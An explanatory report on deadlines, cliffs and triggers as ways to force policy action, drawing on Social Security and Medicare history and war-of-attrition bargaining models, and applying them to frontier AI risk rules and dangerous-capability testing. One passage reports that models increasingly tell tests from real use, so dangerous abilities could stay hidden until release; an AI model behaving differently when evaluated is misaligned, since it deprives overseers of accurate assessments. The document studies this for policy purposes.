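# Deadlines and trigger dates as tools for forcing action on AI risk

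## What are deadlines and triggers, and why apply them to AI risk?

Governments, companies and other bodies use deadlines and triggers to bind themselves in advance to act on a problem. A deadline requires action by a set date, while a trigger requires it once a condition is met, such as a debt passing a set level or an AI model passing a set test. People use them when they expect a hard decision and suspect that they will put it off. Legislatures have done so for decades with pensions, health insurance and taxes, where almost any remedy costs somebody money. Since 2023, AI companies and governments have tried the same approach to the risk that a powerful AI model will help someone build a biological weapon or break into vital computer networks, or will escape its developer's control.

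Budget law has the longer record, and its outcomes are public, so it is the natural place to learn how deadlines and triggers work in practice. But it is an imperfect guide to AI risk. Accountants can measure a pension fund to the dollar, while nobody can yet measure so exactly what an AI model would enable a determined amateur to do. And a legislature that reforms pensions too late can still pay out the missing money afterwards, whereas the harm from an epidemic can't be repaired that way.

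### Four devices

A deadline is a calendar date by which someone must make a decision or face a consequence. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most powerful AI models, contains several. The state's Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the law's definitions, according to *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws.

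A projected exhaustion date is the date when a fund is forecast to become unable to pay all its bills. Legislators don't choose it, and it moves whenever the forecast changes. The Social Security and Medicare Trustees' *Status of the Social Security and Medicare Programs* (2026) gives the fourth quarter of 2032 as the date for the fund that pays US retirement pensions. The previous year's report gave the first quarter of 2033.

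A cliff is a large change in taxes, spending or rules that the law sets for a fixed date unless legislators act first. The change takes effect automatically, whereas somebody may still have to impose the consequence of missing an ordinary deadline. For example, the US tax act of 2017 lowered personal income tax rates only until the end of 2025. Rates would have risen on 1 January 2026 if Congress had not made the lower rates permanent in July 2025.

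A trigger replaces the date with a condition. Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older and disabled people, has a trigger tied to its reliance on general government revenue. Each year the Trustees estimate whether that revenue and a few similar sources will cover more than 45 percent of the programme's costs in any of the next seven fiscal years. If they project this in two consecutive reports, the President must send Congress a bill in response, and Congress must consider it on a fast track. A procedural trigger like this one obliges someone to propose or consider a remedy but changes nothing by itself. An automatic adjustment changes a benefit, tax or rule by formula, with no new decision. For example, the government resets Medicare's premiums for doctors' services every year to match the costs it expects.

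### What it means for a trust fund to run out

A federal trust fund is closer to a set of accounts than to a pot of money that a guardian keeps for its owners. The Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2022) describes it as an accounting mechanism that the Treasury uses to track the income a law dedicates to one purpose and the payments made from it. Congress can change either at any time. Any surplus goes into government bonds, which are the fund's reserves, and the Treasury redeems some of them to cover any shortfall. The retirement fund took in $1,248.8 billion in 2025, mostly from payroll taxes, and spent $1,448.8 billion, so its reserves fell by $200 billion, to about $2.34 trillion. The fund runs out when its reserves reach zero, though workers go on paying payroll tax. Because the fund cannot borrow, it can then pay only from current income, which the Social Security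 and Medicare Trustees expect to cover 78 percent of scheduled benefits.

Even this much-studied event is not fully defined. The law does not specify how the government would cut benefits. As the Congressional Research Service explains, officials could pay full benefits late or reduced benefits on time, and retirees would keep a legal claim to the balance. People also cite a second date, which assumes that Congress merges the retirement fund with the separate fund for disabled workers. The joint reserves would then last until 2034, after which current income would cover 83 percent of benefits. Those joint reserves peaked at $2.91 trillion in 2020, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Social Security* (2026).

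### Frontier developers and tests for dangerous capabilities

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Lawmakers need a more precise definition than "most capable", so they have used computing power. SB 53 covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a broad general-purpose model with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, including later rounds of training. It places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026), a draft federal bill of June 2026 uses the same computing threshold and adds a minimum revenue of $50 million.

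A developer can estimate computing power before training starts, but it is a poor guide to what the finished model can do, so someone has to test the model. A 2024 primer from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, starts with an experiment that would settle whether a model helps people build biological weapons. Researchers would give capable people with no relevant expertise basic equipment and the AI model, and ask them to make and release a biological weapon. A control group would get everything except the model, and the researchers would compare how often each group succeeded. Nobody can run this experiment, so testers approximate it. They may set volunteers laboratory tasks that use a harmless stand-in for the dangerous germ. A cheaper method, which was much more common when the primer appeared, is to give the model alone a set of written questions.

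The UK government's AI Security Institute (formerly the AI Safety Institute), which tests AI models, uses the term "human uplift" for how much a model adds to what people can do with tools such as internet search. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, describes a study in which non-experts had to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol, compared with those who had only the internet. The statistical range was 2.8 to 7.9, so the models clearly helped, but how much they helped is far less certain. Making a working weapon would also take more than a workable protocol.

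Testers can assess hacking more realistically by having the model attack a simulated company network. The AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network, Zero Energy, has strong security controls and no deliberately planted weaknesses, according to its *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The testers switched off the models' cyber safeguards because they wanted to know what the models can do. The institute tests the safeguards separately by having experts try to get past them, a practice known as red-teaming.

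All these tests can mislead. Written questions are easier than the real task, so a model that fails them probably could not guide someone through making a weapon, but a model that passes them may or may not be able to. Scores can be too low if the testers use poor prompts or withhold useful tools, and too high if the model's training data included similar questions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, so a dangerous ability could stay hidden until after release.

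### Five questions to ask of any device

Whether it concerns pensions or AI models, a device of this kind depends on a handful of design choices.

1. What does it measure? A calendar date needs no measurement. A trigger does, and what is easy to count, such as computing power, may be only loosely connected to what people fear.
2. Who declares that the point has come? That person or company may have reasons to stay silent. *Coordinated Pausing*, a paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI, sets out four versions of a scheme in which developers stop work when tests reveal dangerous capabilities. Developers may pause voluntarily under public pressure, agree among themselves to pause, submit to a shared auditor, or face a legal duty to test and pause. The auditor takes the judgement away from the company whose product is at stake. The legal duty leaves the company to run the tests but removes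 its choice about what follows.
3. What is the default consequence, meaning what happens if nobody acts? It may be painful and automatic, or everything may simply stay as it was.
4. Who can cancel or postpone it? Congress can rewrite any date it has set. SB 53 requires large developers to publish their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, but a company may change its published policy if it posts the new version and its reasons within 30 days.
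5. How much lead time does it give? Lead time is the gap between the warning and the harm, and the whole remedy has to fit inside it. The Carnegie Endowment primer suggests a buffer for AI: act when tests show that a model is getting close to the dangerous ability, before it is clearly there.

The answers differ widely among the four examples above.

| | California's review of its definitions | Retirement fund exhaustion | 2017 tax cliff | Medicare funding warning |
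|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it measures | The calendar | Reserves against scheduled benefits | The calendar | Share of costs that general revenue covers |
| Who declares it | Nobody needs to | Trustees forecast it; the accounts confirm it | Nobody needs to | The Trustees |
| Default consequence | The old definitions stand | Income covers only 78 percent of benefits | Tax rates rise | None for patients or taxpayers |
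| Who can cancel or postpone it | The state legislature | Congress, by changing taxes or benefits | Congress | Congress |
| Lead time | 15 months from enactment to the first review | About six years from the 2026 forecast | Eight years | Up to seven years |

### The case for using them on AI, and two fears

Much of the case for deadlines and triggers is that AI can advance faster than lawmakers act. Dario Amodei, in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), argues that AI could go from an amusing toy to something like a nation of geniuses in the several years that Congress can take to act. Amodei runs Anthropic and so has a stake in how lawmakers regulate it, but government testers have measured fast progress too. In late 2025 the AI Security Institute estimated that the length of the hacking tasks that models can complete alone was doubling about every eight months. At that pace, the tasks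 would become eight times as long in the two years that a bill might take to pass. In December 2026 the institute admitted that the speed of progress on its hardest test had surprised it, according to Geo News' *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

Legislation has not kept that pace. The Future of Privacy Forum found many AI bills in Congress by June 2026 but little movement towards enacting them. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group with its own blueprint for federal law, three states had laws on frontier safety policies by August, and the federal government was regularly blocking the release of new models without specifying its criteria. If lawmakers settled on a trigger in advance, developers and the public would at least know the criteria.

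Uncertainty is the other part of the case for deadlines and triggers. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" in which officials may entrench rules that do not work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait for conclusive data. Scholars of technology have long called this problem the Collingridge dilemma, because a technology's effects are often hard to foresee until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei says this is why Anthropic at first backed only disclosure rules. In 2023 and 2024, the company expected serious risks but could not tell what form they would take, so detailed laws might have missed them.

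A trigger lets people agree now on action they will have to take only if a dangerous capability appears. People who expect that capability next year and people who doubt it will ever arrive can therefore accept the same condition. This is the appeal of the if-then commitment, a company's promise to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated level of ability. But the argument assumes that someone can describe the danger well enough to test for it. Where even the danger's form is unknown, Amodei's worry about early legislation also applies to early triggers.

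Deadlines and triggers raise two concerns. The first is that people will wait until the last permitted day to start. Congress passed the 1983 Social Security reform when the retirement fund was nearly empty, and whether that counts as a success or a narrow escape depends on how much harm a late start does. For AI it could do a great deal, since a company cannot build strong security in the week before it needs it.

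The other fear is that people will stop believing the dates. An exhaustion date that shifts from one annual report to the next, or a predicted danger that fails to arrive, may lead people to discount the next warning. Addressing one fear can worsen the other, because waiting for firm evidence makes a warning more credible and false alarms rarer but leaves less time to prepare. AI developers may have little room to compromise, because a capability can go from absent to reliable between one model generation and the next. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, but the AI Security Institute later observed GPT-6 Astra succeed in every run it completed.

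## Why would a deadline speed up a decision, and why might it delay one?

Waiting until the last permitted day can be a calculated choice. Economists explain many late decisions as a war of attrition, in which two sides both want a problem solved, but each would rather the other bore the burden and holds out in the hope that the other will give in first. A deadline that is certain to be painful to miss can force an agreement that might otherwise never have come. But a deadline also gives people a day to wait for, so some who would have settled earlier hold out until then.

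### Waiting for the other side to pay

*Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?* (Alesina and Drazen, 1991) applies this idea to governments that let deficits and inflation grow even though everyone could see that the policy had to end. Its clearest case is France after the First World War. The parties agreed that the deficit had to fall, but not on whose taxes should rise. In 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20 percent across the board. Conservatives preferred indirect taxes, which fell mostly on the poor, and Socialists wanted a tax on wealth, so both opposed the plan. Eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose sharply and investors moved their money abroad. Reform succeeded only in 1926, after the right had consolidated its power, when Raymond Poincaré introduced a programme much like the one he had tried in 1924. In Britain, where the Conservatives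 were dominant throughout, the government stabilised its finances quickly.

In the model, each group compares what it would lose by holding out a little longer with what it would gain if its rival gave in during that time, multiplied by the chance of that happening. It concedes when the loss is larger. Neither group knows how badly delay is hurting the other. The longer both hold out, the tougher each believes its rival to be, until one gives up. Alesina and Drazen show that their result depends on this uncertainty. If everyone knew which group suffered more from delay, that group would concede at once.

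In a simplified, hypothetical version, two identical sides each value winning at V more than conceding, and each month of waiting leaves both worse off by c. If one side's concession date were predictable, the other would wait for it, so each concedes at random at some monthly rate h. Holding out a little longer loses a side c a month and gains it h × V a month on average. The two balance when h = c/V. Since either side can end the standoff, it ends at a rate of 2c/V a month, and the average delay is V/(2c) months.

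If winning is worth V = 12 and each side loses c = 1 per month of waiting, each side concedes at a rate of one-twelfth a month and the average delay is six months. About one standoff in seven lasts longer than a year. On average, each side loses 6 by waiting, so their combined loss of 12 equals the full value of winning.

In the formula, doubling the cost of waiting halves the delay, to three months. Sharing the burden more evenly also shortens it by reducing V, because the loser then pays little more than the winner. In Alesina and Drazen's model, an equal split brings reform immediately. Anything that makes delay more comfortable lengthens it, so they expect countries that protect people from inflation, for instance by linking payments to prices, to put up with inflation for longer.

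### What a last day changes

Alesina and Drazen then add a last day, when debt has grown so large that no group could afford the loser's share of the taxes. If the government will then close the deficit itself, with spending cuts and damaging taxes that hurt everyone badly, groups still holding out would rather concede. When both concede together, a coin toss decides which pays more. The threat ends standoffs that would otherwise have continued. But some groups that would have conceded shortly before the last day now wait for it, because they then have an even chance of paying the smaller share.

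This second effect can be large. With the same illustrative numbers, a coin toss for a prize of 12 is worth 6 on average and each month of waiting subtracts 1, so nobody concedes during the final six months. If the last day is a year away, some standoffs end during the first half of the year at the usual rate, and the rest end on the last day. The average delay is still exactly six months, because the deadline has removed the very long standoffs but lengthened some of the shorter ones. If the last day is only two months away, every standoff ends at two months. In this example, a deadline reduces the average delay only if it is less than six months away, which is the average delay without a deadline.

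So far the penalty has been certain. Suppose instead that it costs each side D if both hold out, and that it takes effect only with probability q. Suppose too that there is no coin toss, so neither side gains anything if both concede, and that each expects the other to concede half the time. Conceding then brings nothing. Holding out wins V half the time and loses qD, on average, the other half. Conceding therefore pays only if qD is greater than V. With V = 12 and D = 20, the outcome depends on whether people believe in the penalty:

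| Probability that the penalty holds (q) | Expected penalty if both hold out (qD) | Average result of holding out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | Gain of 1 | Hold out |
| 0.6 | 12 | 0 | Either |
| 0.8 | 16 | Loss of 2 | Concede |

Each side's expectation about the other matters as much as the penalty. If each expects the other to concede three times in four, holding out is the better choice unless qD exceeds 36, so even a penalty of 20 that is certain to apply is too small. A frightening penalty can therefore fail because each side expects it to make the other concede. A credible penalty does not guarantee agreement either. If both sides adjust until each one's expectation matches what the other actually does, then at q = 0.8 each concedes about 57 percent of the time, and both hold out in about 18 percent of cases. At q = 0.5, both hold out in about 30 percent of cases.

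### Bargaining against the clock

People bargaining in laboratories tend to settle late. In experiments that Roth, Murnighan and Schoumaker published in 1988, pairs bargained by computer over how to share the chance of winning a prize, and neither could win if time ran out before they agreed. Agreements bunched near the deadline. *Bargaining under a deadline* (Gneezy, Haruvy and Roth, 2003) describes this bunching as far less sensitive to the details of a game than other parts of the outcome. It also cites a sample of civil lawsuits in which 70 percent of cases settled in the last 30 days before trial and 13 percent on the day of trial.

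Without a trial date, some of those lawsuits might have dragged on for years, so bunching alone does not show that the deadline slowed anybody down. A better test is to compare the same negotiation with and without a time limit, as Gneezy and colleagues did with 96 people in Boston. One player, the proposer, offered the other a share of 25 tokens worth five cents each. If the responder refused, the proposer could make a higher offer or end the game, leaving both with nothing. Groups had one minute, three minutes or no time limit, and each person played 25 games.

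| Time limit | Average accepted offer, out of 25 tokens | Games that ended in agreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.3 | 87 percent |
| Three minutes | 11.5 | 80 percent |
| One minute | 10.5 | 78 percent |

The time limit helped the proposer, who could wait until the final seconds and then make a take-it-or-leave-it offer. If players cared only about money, a limit would in theory cut the responder's share from 24 tokens to 1. The share actually fell by only two or three tokens, probably because people also cared about fairness. More games also ended with no deal when there was a time limit (last column), even though every player knew exactly when time would run out and lost money by missing it.

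Ma and Manove (1993), in *Bargaining with Deadlines and Imperfect Player Control*, offer one reason why sensible people miss deadlines. In their model, bargainers cannot fully control when an offer arrives. They stall early, make and reject offers later, and usually agree near the deadline, but sometimes miss it. Anyone who needs several steps to complete a deal, as a legislature does, faces the same risk.

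In *Deadline Effects and Inefficient Delay in Bargaining with Endogenous Commitment*, Fershtman and Seidmann (1993) found another cause of delay. They assume that a negotiator who has turned down an offer cannot later accept a worse one. For example, a union leader who rejects a 4 percent pay rise could hardly go back to the members with 3 percent. Under this assumption, both sides delay agreement until the deadline if they are patient enough.

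For example, suppose two sides are dividing 100, and a coin toss will decide who makes the final offer on the last day. One side receives an early offer of 40. If it refuses, it can no longer accept less than 40. If it then wins the toss, it can demand nearly everything, and if it loses, the other side must still offer it 40. Refusing is therefore worth about 70 on average, compared with 40 for accepting. The same reasoning applies to any offer below 100, so offering an early compromise only strengthens the other side's position. Politicians who reject a proposal in public may likewise be unable to accept a worse one later.

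This kind of delay depends on everyone knowing when the deadline is. Calabuig, Cunyat and Olcina (2007) consider negotiators who know that the government could impose a deadline at any time, so they cannot plan to settle just before it. A condition that nobody can date precisely, such as an AI model reaching a given ability, could in principle have the same advantage over a calendar date. But it would work only if people believed that the condition might be met soon and that meeting it would have consequences.

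### Threats that hurt the person who makes them

The probability q that a penalty holds depends largely on whether anyone will want to impose it once the deadline has passed, and often nobody will. A penalty harsh enough to frighten both sides usually hurts the public and the government too, and imposing it after the deadline can no longer produce the agreement it was meant to force. Everyone can foresee this, so the threat may fail from the start.

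The economist Thomas Schelling argued in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) that people can make a threat believable by giving up the power to back down. An army that burns the bridge behind it cannot retreat, so its enemy has reason to expect a fight. Legislatures can rarely do this, because the majority that writes a penalty into law can usually repeal it. The automatic budget cuts that the US Congress enacted in 2011, as a threat it hoped never to carry out, had the same problem.

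Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott showed in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977) that the problem arises even when a government has good intentions and no opponent. Suppose it wants to keep people from building houses on a flood plain, so it announces that it will never build dams there. People know that once the houses exist, the government will prefer building dams to letting them flood, so they build anyway and the government protects them. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that a policy that was sensible when the government announced it is no longer sensible when the time comes to carry it out.

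A moderate penalty that officials could live with may therefore be more effective than a catastrophic one they would certainly prevent. In the earlier illustration, a penalty of 20 that people think 80 percent likely has an expected weight of 16, which outweighs a prize of 12. If legislators double the penalty to 40 and people then think it only 25 percent likely, the expected weight drops to 10, which is less than the prize.

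People sometimes carry out threats at their own expense. In the version of the Boston experiment without a time limit, proposers ended 38 of 300 games, even though doing so lost them money and, on a narrow view of self-interest, nobody should have believed they would. In 25 of those games, the responder had just turned down 13 tokens, slightly more than half the total. Responders had good reason to take the threat seriously, because one who refused 13 tokens to get 14 would have earned only about 11.3 on average. But a proposer who walked away at that point lost at most 55 cents, a small price for punishing greed. This is weak evidence of whether a government would accept a recession, or a company the loss of its main product, to keep its word.

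### Do crises do the work of a deadline?

If governments cannot make their own threats believable, a crisis might supply the pressure instead. Many economists have held that countries reform when things get bad enough. This fits the waiting model, in which a crisis makes holding out more painful. Easterly and Drazen (2001) tested the belief across countries in *Do Crises Induce Reform?* by checking whether economies performed better after extreme trouble than after moderate trouble.

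Whether countries did better after an extreme crisis than after a moderate one depended on the kind of crisis. Countries with extremely high inflation later did better than countries with moderately high inflation. The same was true of the black market premium, the gap between a currency's official exchange rate and its street price. A return to normal after a bad spell might bring the worst cases back towards the moderate ones, but it would not by itself put them ahead. Easterly and Drazen found no similar evidence for large budget deficits, large current account deficits (when a country pays more to the rest of the world than it earns from it) or shrinking income per person. They add that the pattern of foreign aid may help explain the results. Because they measured how economies did afterwards, their results cannot show directly which governments passed reforms.

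One plausible reading is that pain has to be immediate to speed up a decision. Very high inflation hurts most households every week, while a budget deficit can grow for years before many people feel it. In the illustration, cutting the monthly cost of waiting from 1 to 0.1 raises the average delay from six months to five years. The risk of an AI catastrophe is like the deficit, or worse. Until something goes wrong, a developer that postpones expensive precautions may lose nothing by waiting and can go on selling its product.

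The timing of a decision also depends on who holds power. In *Who Adjusts and When?*, Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006) used the waiting model to study when countries brought large deficits and inflation under control. Countries were more likely to do so during a crisis, but also when a new government had just taken office, when one party had a large majority, in presidential systems, and when the executive faced fewer constraints. This fits the French case, in which reform had to wait for one side to win. A deadline may therefore pass without effect if nobody in office at the time is strong enough to impose the costs.

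### What games between two sides leave out

Alesina and Drazen start with cases where everyone agrees that something must change and argues only about who should pay. In disputes over AI, by contrast, some people resist costly safeguards because they hope someone else will pay, but others doubt that the danger exists. Making delay more painful could push the doubters to agree without making them better informed, and if they were right, the deadline would have produced a bad decision. A longer negotiation can also be useful when people disagree because each knows something the other does not, since it gives them time to compare what they know.

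Real disputes also involve more than two parties. Alesina and Drazen can extend their model to several groups if one group agrees to pay a fixed larger share and the others split the remainder. They note that in the general case the remaining groups would start a second war of attrition among themselves, but they did not analyse that case. Several competing AI companies, and governments that each hope another will regulate first, look more like the case they left unsolved.

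Someone outside the game usually sets the deadline. An experimenter ends the session after three minutes, and the players can't extend it. Legislators and companies often write their own deadlines, so unlike the players in Boston, they can agree to postpone the decision. Postponing is especially tempting when it spares both sides a loss today and leaves the harm to people outside the negotiation, such as future pensioners or the potential victims of an engineered epidemic. The models count only the bargaining parties' own losses from delay, so an agreement that suits all of them may still come far too late for everyone else.

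## Do projected exhaustion dates bring reform in time?

To postpone the day a trust fund runs out, Congress has to take money from taxpayers, beneficiaries or another fund, so that day ought to be harder to escape than a deadline legislators set for themselves. Congress has always acted before Social Security or Medicare's hospital fund had to cut payments. But it has usually acted on Social Security with about a year left, and in 1983 it acted with about ten weeks left.

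### The 1977 reform and its failure

From 1975, Social Security paid out more each year than it received. By 1977 the government expected the disability fund to run out by early 1979 and the retirement fund in the early 1980s, according to the Congressional Research Service. Part of the problem was a faulty formula from 1972, which compensated future retirees for inflation twice. In December 1977 Congress corrected the formula and raised payroll taxes. By 1979 the trustees' main forecast was that the programme could pay full benefits until 2032, according to the Brookings Institution's *Social Security* (2023).

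In 1982 the trustees warned that the retirement fund would be unable to pay on time by July 1983. Over three years of forecasts, the projected date had become 49 years earlier. In 1977, forecasters had expected prices to rise 4.7 percent in 1980, but they rose 13.5 percent. Benefits increase with prices, so spending jumped. Payroll tax revenue depends on wages, which fell 4.9 percent after inflation, although the forecasters had expected them to rise 2.4 percent. The extra inflation of 1980 alone cost about $13 billion.

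A bigger reserve would have absorbed much of this. But in 1979 the reserves covered only 26 percent of a year's spending, or about three months, and the trustees expected income to roughly match costs, so an ordinary forecasting error could cause an emergency well before the projected date of 2032.

### How Congress reached a deal in 1983

Congress began with temporary measures. In the autumn of 1980 it redirected some of the disability fund's tax income to the retirement fund. In 1981 President Reagan proposed a reform that relied heavily on benefit cuts, but it failed to win support. Congress then let the retirement fund borrow from the disability and hospital funds, but only until the end of 1982, and only enough to pay benefits through June 1983. The fund borrowed $17.5 billion. The trustees estimated that without the loans, some payments would have been delayed in 1982. Congress therefore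 partly set the July 1983 date itself, by postponing the shortfall and then letting the power to borrow expire.

Reagan also set up a commission in December 1981 under the economist Alan Greenspan. The President, the Senate majority leader and the Speaker of the House each picked five of its 15 members. Its report was due at the end of 1982, after the midterm elections. It met nine times. By its last formal meeting, on 10 December 1982, the members had agreed on the size of the problem but had no plan for solving it.

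According to one account, Senator Bob Dole broke the deadlock with a newspaper article calling for modest steps. Another commissioner, Senator Daniel Patrick Moynihan, then suggested they try again. Five commissioners and several White House officials negotiated in near secrecy, partly at the home of Reagan's chief of staff. Reagan extended the commission's deadline twice while they talked. On 20 January 1983 the commission delivered a report that 12 of the 15 members endorsed.

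Robert Ball, a former head of Social Security who was one of the five, later wrote that people should not take the commission as an example of success, because it had essentially stalled. He credited the January talks, and named the threat of imminent insolvency among the reasons they worked. The commission's members had still helped by agreeing on the size of the shortfall, which let the negotiators focus on who should pay.

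The talks also avoided two traps that bargaining theorists describe. The package was split about evenly between higher revenue and lower benefits, which left each side less to gain by holding out. Reagan and House Speaker Tip O'Neill followed the talks through intermediaries and made no public commitments until the last day, so neither faced the embarrassment of accepting an offer he had already rejected.

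George W. Bush appointed a similar commission in 2001 and Barack Obama another in 2010, when Social Security's trust funds were still decades from exhaustion, and Congress acted on neither commission's plans for the program. The comparison with 1983 is imperfect because Bush had told his commission to include private retirement accounts, which were far more divisive than anything in the 1983 package. Still, it suggests that the approaching exhaustion date did more than the commission to bring about the 1983 reform.

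The commission's package closed about two-thirds of the projected 75-year shortfall, and Congress had to find the rest. The House voted 228 to 202 to raise the age for a full pension from 65 to 67. It rejected the alternative, a higher payroll tax from 2010, by 296 to 132. Both chambers approved the final bill in late March, and Reagan signed it on 20 April.

The government met the July date with measures it could put into effect almost at once. It delayed that year's inflation increase in benefits by six months and brought forward tax rises already in law. Other changes took much longer. The combined payroll tax on employers and workers rose from 10.8 percent in 1983 to 12.4 percent in 1990, according to the Peter G. Peterson Foundation, which campaigns for lower federal debt. The higher pension age began to affect people only in 2000, and its phase-in ends in 2027. Workers thus had at least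 17 years' notice, and Brookings credits that delay with sparing legislators a backlash.

### Why the 1983 reform ran short

After the 1983 reform, the trustees expected Social Security to remain solvent through 2060. But their 1985 report projected exhaustion in 2049, and their 1992 report projected it in 2036 (Edwards 2026, *1983 v. 2032*). The projected date for the combined retirement and disability funds is now 2034.

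Edwards, an economist, puts much of the blame on wage inequality. Workers pay the tax only on earnings up to a cap, which rises with average wages. In 1983 the tax covered 90 percent of all wages. Pay then rose by 62 percent for the 6 percent of workers above the cap and by 17 percent for everyone else, so the share of wages taxed fell to 82.5 percent by 2025. Edwards estimates that this reduced revenue by $112 billion that year. The long slump after the 2008 financial crisis did further damage, and Brookings adds that more people claimed disability benefits than forecasters had expected.

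But Social Security would have faced a shortfall even if every forecast had been right. The 1983 reform was meant to balance income and spending over 75 years taken as a whole. The trustees expected surpluses while the large postwar generation was working, then deficits from about 2025, when many of its members would have retired. It was clear at the time that the deficits would continue after the 75 years ended.

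Suppose a reform gives a fund a surplus of 15 in each of the first 30 years and a deficit of 10 in each of the next 45. Ignoring interest, the surpluses and deficits both add up to 450, so the plan balances over 75 years. In year 76 the reserve is empty and the fund still runs a deficit of 10 every year. But only ten years after the reform, the trustees' new 75-year forecast already shows a shortfall of 100, because it includes ten more deficit years, although nothing unexpected has happened.

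Edwards cites an estimate that this moving window accounts for two-thirds of the growth in the 75-year shortfall between 1983 and 2024. But the window does not explain why the exhaustion date moved earlier, because adding years to the end of a forecast cannot make a fund run out sooner. Only lower income or higher spending can do that, which is why the wage and disability figures matter.

*Why Did Congress Deliberately Schedule Social Security Insolvency?*, an essay in the public policy newsletter Government We Deserve, argues that politicians prefer a 75-year target because it lets them promise more than the programme can permanently afford and leave a later Congress to find the money. Legislators are also reluctant to cut pensions that people already receive, so the closer the exhaustion date gets, the more they have to rely on taxes or borrowing. Raising the pension age would already be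 saving money if it had started ten years ago.

"Deliberately" may be too strong. The 1983 negotiators had weeks to prevent missed payments, and a package that balanced the programme's finances permanently would have had less support. Edwards adds that a projection is not a prediction, and that the reform did what it had to do by preparing for the retirement of the postwar generation. Both views can be right, since the reform gave the programme about another half-century but had no mechanism strong enough to correct its course when conditions changed.

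In the 1990s, experts proposed a remedy called sustainable solvency. A reform meets this standard only if reserves are stable or growing relative to yearly costs at the end of the 75 years. The plan in the simplified example would fail because its reserves are falling to zero.

### Moving money to the disability fund in 2015

The disability fund has its own exhaustion date, and Congress dealt with it in the easiest way available, by shifting tax revenue from the retirement fund. In their 2015 report, the trustees expected the disability fund to run out in late 2016, after which income would cover about 81 percent of benefits. A budget law that President Obama signed that November raised the disability fund's share of the payroll tax from 1.8 to 2.37 percent of wages for three years and lowered the retirement fund's share by the same amount, so workers paid no more tax than before. The law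 also included modest savings, such as closing a loophole that had let some couples collect extra retirement benefits.

Congress had made a similar shift in 1994, and in 1995 the trustees forecast that the disability fund would last until 2016. Their later forecasts moved the date well into the 2020s, then back toward 2016. Legislators had two decades of warning, some of it contradictory, and acted about a year before the fund was due to run out.

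The patch worked out better than expected because fewer people applied for disability benefits than the trustees had forecast. By 2021, the trustees expected the disability fund to last until 2057, so a permanent cut in disability benefits in 2015 would have been a mistake. But the money for the patch came from the retirement fund, which is now the fund closest to running out.

### The 2032 date and what Congress has done about it

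The trustees forecast in June 2026 that the retirement fund will run out in the last quarter of 2032, which implies a benefit cut of about 22 percent. The average recipient, who gets $2,071 a month, would lose roughly $450 of it, according to the Office of Senator Dick Durbin's *Durbin, Cassidy, Kaine, Tillis, King, Cornyn, Coons, Armstrong Introduce Bipartisan Proposal* (2026). Senators elected in November 2026 and the president elected in 2028 will still be in office in late 2032.

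Shortly before this forecast, Congress had made the shortfall worse. In 2024, as Government We Deserve points out, it raised benefits for many state and local government workers without raising revenue. It did so partly by repealing a benefit reduction from the 1983 reform. The 2025 tax act then reduced the income tax on Social Security benefits, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare* (2026). That tax helps fund both Social Security and Medicare's hospital fund.

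The main response since June has been the PROMISE Act, a procedural bill that eight senators from both parties introduced on 14 July. It would have an independent advisory board send Congress a bill that keeps Social Security solvent for at least 50 years. Committees could amend the board's bill but not block it, since it would go to the full House and Senate even if they did nothing. If party leaders then failed to bring it up, any member could. Members could offer substitutes that met the same 50-year standard, and a final vote would come after 100 hours of debate.

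Passage would take a majority in the House and three-fifths of the Senate. If the vote failed, taxes and benefits would stay as they were. The PROMISE Act is thus a procedural trigger, like Medicare's funding warning, though leaders would find it harder to ignore. Its 50-year standard would also allow a plan to run short sooner than the 1983 plan was meant to. The sponsors' partial answer is a recurring review, which would take place every ten years, or sooner if the trustees found the programme had fallen below 50 years of solvency, as The Motley Fool's *The Promise Act Would Push Congress to Vote on Social Security Reform* (2026) explains.

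AARP, the largest lobby for older Americans, opposes the fast track, and the bill was still a proposal on 1 December, according to FinanceBuzz's *AARP Strongly Objects to a Social Security Proposal in Congress* (2026). FinanceBuzz also reports that a House bill from June would create a new bipartisan commission instead. Neither has much chance this year. Republicans lost both chambers in the November elections, and most of the agenda for their final weeks in control has stalled (Rosenberg and Rainey, *GOP Hopes Fade for Major Lame-Duck Agenda*, 2026).

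### Medicare's moving date

Medicare's hospital fund pays mainly for inpatient care and gets most of its income from a payroll tax. In 1970, four years after the programme began, the trustees first forecast that the fund would run out, and they have named a specific year in 51 annual reports since then. Thirty-three of those reports named 2025 or an earlier year, and the fund was still paying its bills in full after each of those years. The trustees assume that the law will stay the same, and Congress often changed it, so the fund's survival doesn't make the 33 forecasts wrong.

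The lead time, from the year of a report to the projected year of exhaustion, has ranged from two years to 28. The table, which uses the Congressional Research Service's list of projections, shows seven short lead times and what happened after each.

| Report | Projected exhaustion | Lead time | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | 1972 | 2 years | The trustees moved the date to 1973 in their next report |
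| 1972 | 1976 | 4 years | The tax rate rose from 0.6 to 1 percent in 1973, for workers and employers alike; the next two reports gave no date |
| 1982 | 1987 | 5 years | Congress enacted a payroll tax increase that year; by the 1985 report the date was 1998 |
| 1993 | 1999 | 6 years | Congress removed the cap on earnings subject to the tax; the date moved to 2001 |
| 1997 | 2001 | 4 years | Congress cut payments to hospitals and private health plans; the date moved to 2008 |
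| 2009 | 2017 | 8 years | The 2010 health reform slowed payment growth and raised taxes on high earners; the date moved to 2029 |
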